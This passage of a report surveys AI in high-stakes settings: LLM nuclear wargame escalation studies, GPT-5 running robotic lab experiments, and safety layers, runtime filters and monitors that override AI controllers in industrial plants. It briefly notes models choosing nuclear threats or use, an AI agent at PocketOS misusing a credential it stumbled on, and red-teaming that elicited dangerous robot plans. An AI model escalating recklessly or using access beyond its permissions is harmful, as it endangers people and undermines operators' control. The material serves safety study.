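In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected similar escalation in their own game but did not find it at first. The game involved a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and the models set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. The models carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The game led to nuclear use when that side received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

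League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed two of Payne's conditions at once, so they do not know which change mattered. The objective is a plausible explanation, because Payne's rules also rewarded the side that escalated. This is only partly reassuring, because a government would probably give an AI adviser objectives too, and "settle the dispute on our terms" is a fairly normal one.

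The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used single questions instead of a game. It gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the half of the scenarios that concerned escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Most of these answers were threats, and the highest rate of actual use was 1.9%.

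| Study | Format | Nuclear result |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight nations, 14 turns | Use in 0% to 0.2% of actions, or about 7% for the model without safety training |
| Payne | Two nations, up to 40 turns | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson | Two nations, a few runs | Use only after one side received an explicit objective |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single questions | Threat or use in 8% to 23% of answers on escalation |

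These rates measure different things. Models have many chances to use a weapon in a long game, so a small rate per action can still produce a high rate per game. If two models each used nuclear weapons on 2% of their turns, at least one of them would do so in about 55% of 20-turn games.

### Comparisons with people

The evidence on whether models are more aggressive than people is limited. Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, without nuclear options, in which models could respond more aggressively than national security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were close to people's at first but diverged in later rounds, and the models' explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation.

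No human group played Payne's game, so his 95% figure has no direct comparison. The fact that leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 is not an equivalent comparison, because they were not playing a scored game. League and Dawson also note that people tend to act more readily in wargames than they would in reality. A useful study would give officials and models the same game, with the same objectives and deadlines.

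### Objections and replies

A model may choose dramatic moves because it treats the crisis as fiction, with nothing at stake. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and by not mentioning a simulation. That probably helped only a little, since the scenario still looked very much like a game, with nations named after colours and a fixed list of actions.

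Another objection is that models can be expected to escalate because of the material they learn from. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), two nuclear specialists point out that writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on accepting defeat or ending a war. They also argue that people can learn about language models from such games, but little about how human leaders would behave.

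Payne accepts that Cold War details could prime the models but says they did not determine the outcome, because the three models behaved very differently with the same background and kept their styles when they switched sides. These differences do not rule out an effect from the setting, since a comparison between the models would not reveal a push towards conflict that affected all three. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that nobody is giving language models control of nuclear weapons, but that their habits matter because they are starting to advise human strategists.

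Small changes to the question can also change a model's answer. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In Jensen and colleagues' test, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases.

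This makes any single rate of nuclear use a poor predictor of what a model would do in a real crisis. It is also a reason not to rely on the model's advice, because an official who asks once will not know that asking again might have produced a different recommendation. Asking several times would reveal this instability, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Promises of human control

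Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea have not.

Governments' commitments to human control over nuclear weapons differ in scope. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint commitment that year to "human control and involvement". In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The US–China wording covers only the decision itself, while the 2022 commitments also cover the information behind it, which is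 where the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The committee vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution. Such resolutions do not bind governments. Several states have made the same commitment themselves but did not support the Assembly's demand for it.

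None of these promises rules out using AI in warning or planning. Payne notes that militaries already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions. Little public information exists about which warning systems use AI now, or how often those systems are wrong.

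A person can also take part in a launch decision without having much control over it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Those officers would have had little besides the system's own signals to judge by. A promise to keep a human in the loop would be stronger if it also required that whoever makes the decision can check the warning against a source that does not pass through the same software.

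## Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory combines software that chooses experiments with robots that carry them out. Many run overnight with nobody in the room. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix and bake powders in search of new materials. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops, and a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from home and tries to fix the problem using the laboratory's cameras (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

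### How GPT-5 ran protein experiments

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted a cheaper mixture for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with material extracted from cells rather than in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the cycle in detail in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

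GPT-5 designed one plate at a time, each with 384 tiny wells, enough for four copies of 78 mixtures plus reference samples. A validation program checked that the design used available ingredients, permitted volumes and the required controls. Ginkgo's software then turned the design into machine instructions. Robotic arms and a track moved the plate between instruments that dispensed the liquids, kept them warm and measured how brightly the finished protein glowed. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notebook entries about them and designed the next round.

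Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 of these plates and tested about 29,500 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, which also appear in the paper. The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

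Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols and tested the best mixtures by hand in larger tubes. When GPT-5 identified large differences in results between supposedly identical wells, staff reformulated several stock solutions. They also improved the DNA and the cell extract between rounds. The $698 figure comes from another group's published work, not a side-by-side test, so better materials may explain part of the gain. The mixture was also tuned for a single protein. The team tried another of its top mixtures on twelve other proteins and could detect only nine.

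GPT-5 thus had wide authority over what went into each well and none over how the robots moved.

### Where errors enter

In one plate design, GPT-5 converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Every well ended up with only two sugars in it, and none made any protein. In another design, GPT-5 changed the fixed volume of a base solution to fit in more of the other ingredients, and the wells received more liquid than intended. The team then added a check for this second mistake. Software can catch the conversion error by confirming that each well's ingredients add up to the right volume and include the essential ones.

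Smith and colleagues describe such errors as quite rare, at two plates in 480. But the 480 plates had already passed validation, and the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as the experiment needed because some would fail. The figure also includes only flaws that somebody noticed afterwards. Even at that rate, a laboratory running ten plates a day would run a flawed one about every 24 days. Here each error wasted a plate, but a thousandfold error in a heating time could be dangerous.

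**Mislabelled or incompatible materials.** A validation program relies on the label to identify what is in a bottle. A barcode scanner can catch a bottle in the wrong slot, but detecting a wrong label requires testing the liquid. At Ginkgo, an instrument read each plate before the reactions began to confirm that the reference protein and the cell extract were present. This check protects the result, but a check for dangerous combinations has to happen before anything is mixed. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes using a table of incompatible chemicals to block such combinations, but this also depends on correct labels.

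If a hot plate's temperature probe is in the wrong vessel, the controller keeps heating past the requested temperature, just as a stuck level sensor keeps a pump running. Limiting the requested temperature does not prevent this, because the request was correct. After two incidents in ordinary laboratories, the University of Chicago's *Hot Plate Lessons Learned* (2021) advised researchers to mark wires they could confuse and always to watch the initial heating, but an unattended automated laboratory has no one there to watch.

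Suppose a mixture that should stay at 60°C starts warming by 2°C a minute and becomes dangerous at 100°C, 20 minutes later. A separate sensor raises an alarm at 70°C, after five minutes. If the student on call takes ten minutes to wake up and eight to log in and find the fault, the student will turn off the heater three minutes too late. A thermostat that cuts the heater's power at 70°C would act in time. It would not stop a reaction that produces its own heat, which is why the amount of material also matters.

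Past success can make a dangerous experiment look safe. The University of Delaware's *Incident Involving Unattended Reaction* describes an explosion and fire in an ordinary laboratory, with no AI involved. The researcher had reportedly done the reaction before with the same apparatus, but the reaction needed a high-pressure reactor. An AI model that learns only from completed runs could also conclude that an unsafe setup is safe.

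A system that tests thousands of mixtures and pursues those with the best results will also pursue some that scored well only because of measurement error. At Ginkgo, identical wells typically varied by about 17%, so the average of four wells varies by about 8.5%. If 1,000 mixtures were equally good, the best of them would still appear about 28% better than average by chance. Repeating the test exposes most of these false leads, and the team retested its leading mixtures.

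A reference sample with a known value, or a second instrument of a different type, can expose a faulty instrument when repeating the measurement does not. The survey *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) warns that overconfident models can repeatedly choose experiments that look promising in predictions but fail under measurement noise.

Interpretation can also fail when the instruments work. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials by itself. After publication, outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected.

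At the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, robot collisions broke glass doors on a dosing machine because programmers forgot the command to open them. AI played no part in these errors. In *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues describe a program that checks each command against rules, such as "the door must be open before the arm enters". It can also simulate the arm's path. After each action, it compares the state the devices report with the expected state.

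To test RABIT, a colleague played a careless programmer and introduced 16 errors. The program caught 8 at first, 12 after improvements and 13 with the simulator. It caught all six errors that could have broken expensive equipment, and raised no false alarms. But it did not detect that an arm had carried on without a vial, because the gripper had no sensor. It also could not reliably predict collisions between two arms. When the researchers tried to place both arms on one map, the positions were off by 3 centimetres on average, so they let only one arm move at a time or put a virtual wall between the two.

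The same checks would work on commands from an AI model. Wattoo and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen errors are too few to estimate how often the program would fail in use. They also point out that stopping is not always safe, because a halted arm may be holding a volatile substance where someone could bump into it.

### What safety tests measure

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of laboratory safety knowledge. It tested 19 models, all now old, on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios in which they had to identify hazards or predict consequences. The models did worst at spotting improper operation of equipment, averaging 53%. One small model scored highest in hazard identification, partly because it wrote longer lists. When every model had to name the same number of hazards, it lost its lead over two related models.

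*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 164 tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions, find the hazards and write a safe plan, which could mean stopping or refusing.

In a third test, models had to decide from images whether a robot operation had already gone wrong. *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 20,000 operations, some with a slipping grip, a skipped step or a dangerous mixture.

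| Test | Best general-purpose model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, text multiple choice | GPT-4o, 87% | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, identifying hazards | GPT-4o-mini, 68% | – |
| Sun and colleagues, multiple choice | o3, 79% | People, 92% |
| Sun and colleagues, overall safety score | GPT-5.2, 54% | People, 87% |
| Wang and colleagues, detecting a failure | Qwen3-VL-8B, 60% | Specialised model, 91% |

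Multiple-choice results are a poor guide to safe planning. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2% on Sun and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but their plans scored 42% and 51% for safety. In the more dangerous tasks, GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk 33% of the time, compared with 5.5% for people. The models also tended to overlook transparent glassware, a serious weakness in a chemistry laboratory. The safety scores are imperfect because GPT-4o graded some of the answers and a safe plan could lose marks for differing from the experts' version. Newer models may do better.

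In the failure test, GPT-5.4 scored 52%, about what guessing would achieve if half the operations had failed. The specialised model scored 91% on the kinds of simulated scene it had trained on. When the specialised model supervised a simulated robot, the robot completed 4 to 16 percentage points more of its tasks.

Even 91% accuracy may not be enough for a working laboratory. Suppose one operation in 100 fails and the monitor misjudges 9% of failures and 9% of successes. In 1,000 operations, it would catch about nine of the ten failures but also raise about 89 false alarms, and staff might well switch it off. Another laboratory that Wattoo and colleagues visited had stopped using its safety sensors because of possible false alarms and malfunctions.

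A written test also supplies facts that someone at the bench would have to notice. It does not measure whether a model spots a cracked flask, reacts before a mixture boils over or abandons an experiment it was told to finish. The score also does not account for limits on what the model can do in the laboratory. A model with a mediocre score may be fairly safe if it can only choose among approved ingredients in tiny volumes, while one that controls the heaters directly could do harm even if it has an excellent score and makes only one mistake in a thousand.

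### Why so few accidents are on record

There appears to be no public record of an AI-directed experiment causing an injury, fire or chemical release. The few documented accidents in automated laboratories of any kind include the broken doors at the Hein Lab and the robot arm that one of its researchers drove into nearby equipment.

The risk may be low so far because there are few automated laboratories, and automation leaves fewer people near the experiments. Many of these laboratories also work with very small amounts. At Ginkgo, for example, a full plate held less than 8 millilitres of reacting liquid. Small volumes limit fires and toxic releases, but they give less protection against harmful microbes, which can multiply.

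Underreporting is just as plausible for minor accidents, since a laboratory has little reason to publish an account of a broken door. Wang and colleagues simulated their failures partly because real data are scarce, and the soft-matter survey recommends that laboratories publish failed experiments along with successful ones. A death or serious injury is harder to overlook. Zhou and colleagues cite US Chemical Safety Board figures that include 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries from accidental chemical releases of all kinds between April 2020 and July 2024.

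The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence that severe accidents have been rare, but it tells us almost nothing about near misses. It also covers a short period. If 50 laboratories had each run for two years without a serious accident, each laboratory's true rate could still be as high as 3% a year. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) argues for building in safeguards now, as these laboratories take on a wider range of chemical processes.

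### Safeguards before and during a run

The simplest safeguard is a list of approved operations. GPT-5 could fill in a plate design but could not write new robot protocols, so a bad idea usually led to a poor mixture rather than an unexpected robot movement. The restriction also limits the science the model can do, because it cannot invent new procedures. For most routine work, the added safety seems worth that limitation.

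Simulating a run beforehand can catch errors that a list of permitted actions misses, such as two permitted movements whose paths cross. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a fixed sequence in which the system reserves the equipment, simulates the step, tests the simulated result against safety limits, carries out the step and confirms what happened. If a check fails, the system cancels the step and returns to the previous state. Returning to the previous state works for a reservation or a robot's position, but not for chemicals that have already reacted.

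The same proposal includes a runtime filter that changes a command as little as possible to keep it safe. For a heater, the rule could be

allowed heating rate = γ × (temperature limit − current temperature)

With a limit of 80°C and γ at 0.1 per minute, the mixture can warm by at most 1°C a minute at 70°C and 0.2°C a minute at 78°C. If a model sets the heating rate to 3°C a minute at 70°C, the filter reduces it to 1°C a minute. The method assumes that the temperature reading is right and that the heater has enough influence over the temperature. The second assumption fails once a reaction produces much heat of its own. *Safe-SDL* provides mathematical support for its design but no record of accidents prevented.

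Physical barriers work even when the software is wrong. An enclosure keeps people away from a moving arm and contains splashes. An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met. For example, a switch can cut a robot's power when someone opens the door. Where people and robots share a room, *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends monitoring the distance between them, limiting the robot's force and testing that the stop function works. *Chemist Eye* adds cameras and an AI model to detect fires, accidents and missing protective equipment. This seems useful as an additional check, but too fallible to replace a smoke detector.

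Limits on the quantity of hazardous material reduce the harm when all other safeguards fail. They should cover the total amount in the room as well as the amount used in each experiment, because a robot that handles 20 microlitres at a time may draw from a much larger bottle.

### Remote customers and government laboratories

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who submit their instructions as computer code and may never visit. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology, notes that customers find it hard to check how the laboratory handled their samples. The operator did not design the experiment and may not know its purpose.

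Customer screening checks who is ordering and whether they have a legitimate reason. Order screening checks the materials and steps, for example by comparing requested DNA with known dangerous sequences. Both mainly guard against deliberate misuse, though order screening can also catch an honest mistake, such as a solvent that would damage the equipment. An approved customer's AI agent can still send a harmful order that looks routine. Little public information exists on how thoroughly cloud laboratories screen orders or how often they reject one.

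US government laboratories are moving the same way under the Genesis Mission, a programme launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. According to Power Magazine, the order set a 240-day deadline for a review of federal laboratories' capacity for AI-directed experiments. That deadline fell in July 2026, but no results appear to be public.

LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that the order requires the Department of Energy to follow rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, and to vet outside users strictly. The order refers to no new or existing regulations. Its requirements mostly concern security, and none specifies when a robot must stop or how much material it may handle unattended. Ordinary workplace safety rules still apply, but the US laboratory standard that Sun and colleagues used for their test dates from 1990. No binding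 standard specifically for AI-run laboratories appears to have taken effect in 2026.

Automated laboratories are becoming more closely linked. Carnegie Mellon University's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement* announces a federally funded project with Argonne and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories to build AI agents that coordinate experiments across several sites with minimal human involvement. A false reading at one site could affect experiments at the others before anyone repeats the measurement. Another federal laboratory, Pacific Northwest, is working on "assured autonomy" and assembling a support team of specialists, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Enters a Storming Phase Under the Genesis Mission*.

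The ADePT framework calls for unattended laboratories to have a formal safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe within stated limits. It also calls for researchers to publish each step's error rate, any failures and how the system recovered. The Department of Energy could make both a condition of its funding, which would also help show whether few accidents are on record because laboratories are safe or because accidents go unreported.

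## Isolation and independent protection

An AI error can reach machinery only through some connection, so removing the connection or restricting what can pass through it can contain the error. Where the AI has to stay connected, a plant needs separate equipment that can bring the process to a safe state when the AI is wrong. Both kinds of barrier can fail if they share a sensor, a network or an account with the system they guard against.

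### Separate networks and one-way data

Many plants keep their controllers on a network with no direct route to the office or the internet. Data passes in or out through a small intermediate network, where a computer on one side leaves a file and a computer on the other collects it. If an AI agent in the office goes wrong, as the one at PocketOS did, it cannot send a command directly to a pump.

A data diode is stricter because it has a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the office's side, so data can leave the plant but nothing can come back. A forecasting model in the office can receive the water tank's level every second but cannot change the set point, even if it has the operator's password. CISA prefers this general kind of arrangement, in which the plant sends out the data an AI system needs and the system has no standing access to the plant.

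Separation often fails because of overlooked connections. A supplier may have a remote link for maintenance, or a contractor may plug in a laptop that was recently on the internet. CISA warns that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, so a plant could accidentally add an outside connection when it replaces an old controller.

A one-way link does not stop bad advice either. If the forecasting model wrongly predicts a busy afternoon, an operator who reads the forecast can still raise the tank's set point by hand. An AI system that controls equipment directly needs a path for its commands, so it usually has to run inside the plant's network. Its errors can then reach the equipment even though isolating the network protects the AI from outside faults.

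Warnings that have to leave the site are another weak point, as the German hotel's unread chlorine emails suggest. An urgent alarm should sound inside the plant without relying on any outside service.

### Credentials that expire

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced that it and five other agencies had written guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions its task needs, and login credentials that expire when the job is done. The system should also check an agent's permission at every request. If it checks only when the agent starts, the agent can keep using a permission after somebody withdraws it.

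Expiry greatly reduces the chance that an agent finds a working credential by accident. A token that exists for ten minutes a week is valid only 0.1% of the time. The token at PocketOS was still valid when the agent came across it. But expiry doesn't prevent an agent that is authorized to use a token from taking the wrong action while the token is valid.

Narrow permissions can also fail when agents act on one another's requests without checking them. For example, a scheduling agent may not be allowed to open the tank's drain, but it could mistakenly ask a control agent that is allowed to, and the control agent would open it.

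### Safety instrumented systems

A safety instrumented system uses separate sensors, logic and actuators to bring a process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. For the tank, this could be a second level sensor of a different type, a small logic unit and a switch in the pump's power supply. If the water reaches 2.9 metres, the switch cuts the power regardless of what the controller or an AI system commands. This system protects equally well against a stuck reading, an invented set point and an operator's typing mistake, because it responds only to the water level.

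The international standard IEC 61508 grades such systems by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous events stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 90% to 99% |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% |
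| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

The standard also sets requirements for design, software and management, because a probability calculated from component failures does not cover mistakes in the specification.

Regular testing matters because a safety system spends nearly all its time doing nothing, and a fault can stay hidden until the day it is needed. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ per year and staff test the system every T years, the average probability of failure is about

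λ × T ÷ 2

With λ at 0.02 and a test every year, the probability is 0.01. If the plant tests every five years to save money, the probability rises to 0.05.

Plants often use three sensors and shut down when any two detect danger. If each sensor has a 1% chance of having failed, the chance that at least two have failed independently is about 0.03%. One faulty sensor also cannot cause a false shutdown, which matters because staff may switch off a system that keeps stopping production for no reason. But if 5% of sensor failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as sludge in the tank, that adds 0.05%, which is more than the risk from independent failures.

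In December 2005, a level gauge stuck on a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, and petrol kept flowing in. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the petrol reached a high level, but it did not work because the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the right position was missing. The tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The accident did not involve AI. The safety switch was independent of the gauge, as it should have been, but it had a hidden fault.

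Safety instrumented systems also protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw. The tank's system, for example, has no limit set for a chemical that does not belong in the water. And the systems need a safe state to switch to, which is easy to provide for a pump but much harder for an aircraft in flight or a power grid.

### How layers add up, and when they stop counting

Engineers estimate the combined effect of several barriers by multiplying their failure probabilities. In one plant, a dangerous event arises 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. An operator who responds to an alarm fails to stop it 1 time in 10, and a shutdown system fails 1 time in 100. The accident rate is

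0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the event disables neither barrier and the barriers fail independently of each other. If the alarm depends on the same AI system that caused the event, it no longer counts as a barrier, and the rate rises to 0.001 per year.

| Arrangement | Dangerous events a year | Alarm fails | Shutdown fails | Accidents a year |
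|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and shutdown both independent of the AI | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
| Alarm depends on the AI | 0.1 | Always | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| Better AI halves the events, but the alarm depends on it | 0.05 | Always | 1 in 100 | 0.0005 |
| Alarm and shutdown both use the faulty sensor that misled the AI | 0.1 | Always | Always | 0.1 |

A better controller can therefore leave a plant less safe. In the third row, the AI prevents half of the dangerous events, but the accident rate is still five times the original because the plant has lost its alarm. The plant's daily records would show an improvement because these events are much more common than accidents.

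Accident rates also depend on how often dangerous events occur. If an AI system causes one a year instead of one a decade, every accident rate in the calculation is ten times higher, even though the barriers work as well as before. A plant that adds AI should therefore count how often its safety system has to act. An increase would give warning long before an accident.

The 1 in 10 figure for the alarm assumes an operator with enough time and few distractions. The tank's operator has 200 seconds and perhaps other alarms to deal with, and so might do worse.

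### Switching to a simpler controller

A safety instrumented system usually stops the process, which is expensive. A runtime filter can act earlier and keep the process running.

One version has two controllers. The complex one, which may be an AI system, normally runs the process. The simple one follows rules that engineers have verified. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the process safe if it took over now. If that is about to stop being true, the monitor switches control to the simple controller.

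The tank's monitor must allow time for the simple controller to stop the pump gently. If that takes 20 seconds and the factory might stop drawing water at any moment, the level could rise by up to 5 millimetres a second, or 10 centimetres in all. To keep the water from reaching the power switch's limit of 2.9 metres, the monitor must hand over control at 2.8 metres at the latest. Handing over at 2.7 metres leaves another 10 centimetres for errors in the level reading.

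The US F-16 fighter has software that predicts the aircraft's path. If a crash into the ground is imminent, the software takes control from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. It has saved more than ten pilots. The system guards against human error rather than AI error, but it shows that a simple program can safely override a more capable controller at the last moment.

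The design fails if the simple controller cannot handle the situation when it takes over. Control may also switch back and forth if it returns to the AI as soon as the level drops, so it is safer to require a person to restore the AI's control.

### Control barrier functions

Instead of replacing the AI's command altogether, a filter can change it just enough to keep the process safe, like the heating limit proposed for automated laboratories. A control barrier function, h, measures the distance from danger. The process is safe as long as h is zero or more. The filter allows h to fall, but only slowly when it is already small:

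rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how cautious the filter is. If the rule always holds, h can approach zero but never falls below it.

For the tank, h can be the distance in metres between the water level and a limit of 2.8 metres. With α at 0.005 per second, the level may rise by 4 millimetres a second at 2 metres, by 1 millimetre a second at 2.6 metres and not at all at 2.8 metres. Each extra litre a second raises the level by half a millimetre a second, and the factory draws 5 litres a second, so the rule becomes

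highest allowed inflow = 5 + 10 × h

| Water level | h | Highest allowed inflow | Result if the AI asks for 10 litres a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0.8 | 13 litres a second | No change |
| 2.3 m | 0.5 | 10 litres a second | No change |
| 2.6 m | 0.2 | 7 litres a second | Filter reduces the inflow to 7 |
| 2.8 m | 0 | 5 litres a second | Filter reduces the inflow to 5, and the level stops rising |

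The filter would make even a set point of 3.5 metres harmless, because the level would settle just below 2.8 metres even as the AI kept sending requests for more water.

### Wrong models and bad sensors

The guarantee depends on the filter's model of the tank, including the 5 litres a second that the factory draws. If the factory closes for the evening and draws only 2, a filter still set for 5 permits an inflow of 5 litres a second at 2.8 metres, so the level keeps rising. The filter would not cut the inflow to 2 until the level reached 3.1 metres, which is above the top of the 3-metre walls. If the AI keeps requesting full flow and nothing else stops the pump, the tank overflows less than four minutes after the water passes 2.8 metres.

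Engineers can avoid this by assuming the worst case, in which the factory draws nothing. The rule is then 10 × h, and the tank cannot overflow however much the demand changes. But while the factory draws its usual 5 litres a second, the pump can no longer raise the level above 2.3 metres, so the plant loses half a metre of the tank, or 1,000 litres of storage.

Both versions of the filter fail if the sensor sticks. At a stuck reading of 2 metres, the first version keeps allowing the full 10 litres a second and the cautious one allows 8. Both are more than the factory draws, so the water keeps rising. A small constant error is less serious. If the sensor reads 5 centimetres low, the level settles at 2.85 metres, still below the rim. Because a sensor can stick, the filter needs its own sensor, or at least a comparison between two sensors of different types. The plant also still needs the power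 switch in case the filter fails.

### Tests with language models

Tests of filters around language models are still few and small. Gopali and colleagues ran 15 trials of one system on a simulated water tank, and the forecast passed the critical level in only eight. The system brought the predicted peak below the limit in five of those eight, a better result than 5 successes in 15 suggests. In the three failures, the chosen plan lowered the predicted peak by only 29 to 69 millimetres, probably because the peak was too soon for much water to drain first.

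A more serious limitation is that the same program chose each plan and judged whether it had worked. A trial counted as a success if the filter's adjusted forecast was below the limit, and no test on a real or independently simulated tank confirmed the result. In the first trial, the forecast peak ranged from 1,059 to 1,183 millimetres depending on the forecasting model, so differences between the forecasts may explain some of the difference in success rates.

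The filter rejected 16 of the 24 proposals, but mostly or entirely because another proposal was better. Gopali and colleagues write that the language model sometimes proposed adding water to an overfull tank and that the filter blocked these proposals, yet their trial-by-trial results list no such rejection. The test therefore shows little about how often the filter prevented something dangerous. A full cycle took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, during which the level in the factory's tank would rise by about half a centimetre. That is fast enough for a tank but would have been far too slow for the Spanish grid in April 2025.

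In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested RoboGuard, a filter for robots that follow plans from a language model. When people deliberately tried to get dangerous plans out of the model, the filter reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. It may be better or worse at catching plans that are dangerous by accident. RoboGuard uses a second language model to interpret the safety rules for each setting, so it is not fully independent of the technology it checks.

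A failure rate of 2.5% would fall within the range for SIL 1, the lowest level, but the comparison is generous to the filter. A safety instrumented system's rating rests on analysis and repeated tests of the installed equipment, while a filter's result in one set of experiments may not hold at a different plant. Du and Chan find that formal safety assurances often weaken as models in control systems become more capable.

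### What governments advise

Nine agencies, including CISA, published guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025. They first ask plant owners to consider whether established technology would meet their needs. Owners who still choose AI should set minimum performance levels in advance, and return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI falls below them. Staff need a procedure for bypassing the AI and enough practice to run the plant without it. The agencies also recommend testing the AI on non-production equipment and recording its actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's.

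CISA's guidance advises owners to ask suppliers whether a product can work without a continuous internet connection, and to insist on being able to turn off its AI features. It also advises limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical standard for how reliable an AI system or its fallback must be.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter about what agents may do. It covers agents built on language models and recommends using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. High-risk agents should run in separate areas, no agent should be able to change its own logs, and operators should be able to restore an earlier working version. In uncertain situations, an agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which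 actions need approval.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies propose requiring several agents to agree first. Their agreement adds little protection if they all run on the same model. A fixed limit on the command would usually be cheaper and more independent.

The May guidance concerns IT systems and refers readers to the December document for OT. A plant owner who follows both would keep language model agents away from anything that can hurt people. That seems right for now, because there is little evidence about filters.

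### Standards for AI in safety functions

No finished international standard yet explains how to give an AI system a safety integrity level (SIL). The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. But it is a technical report, which describes methods without setting requirements.

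A successor, TS 22440, is being prepared. ISO/IEC registered its first part, on requirements, in May 2024. Comments on a draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to a standards register's entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. No part appears to have been published by early December. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, keeps the same three uses and adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. CISA also notes that current technical standards for AI mainly cover IT.

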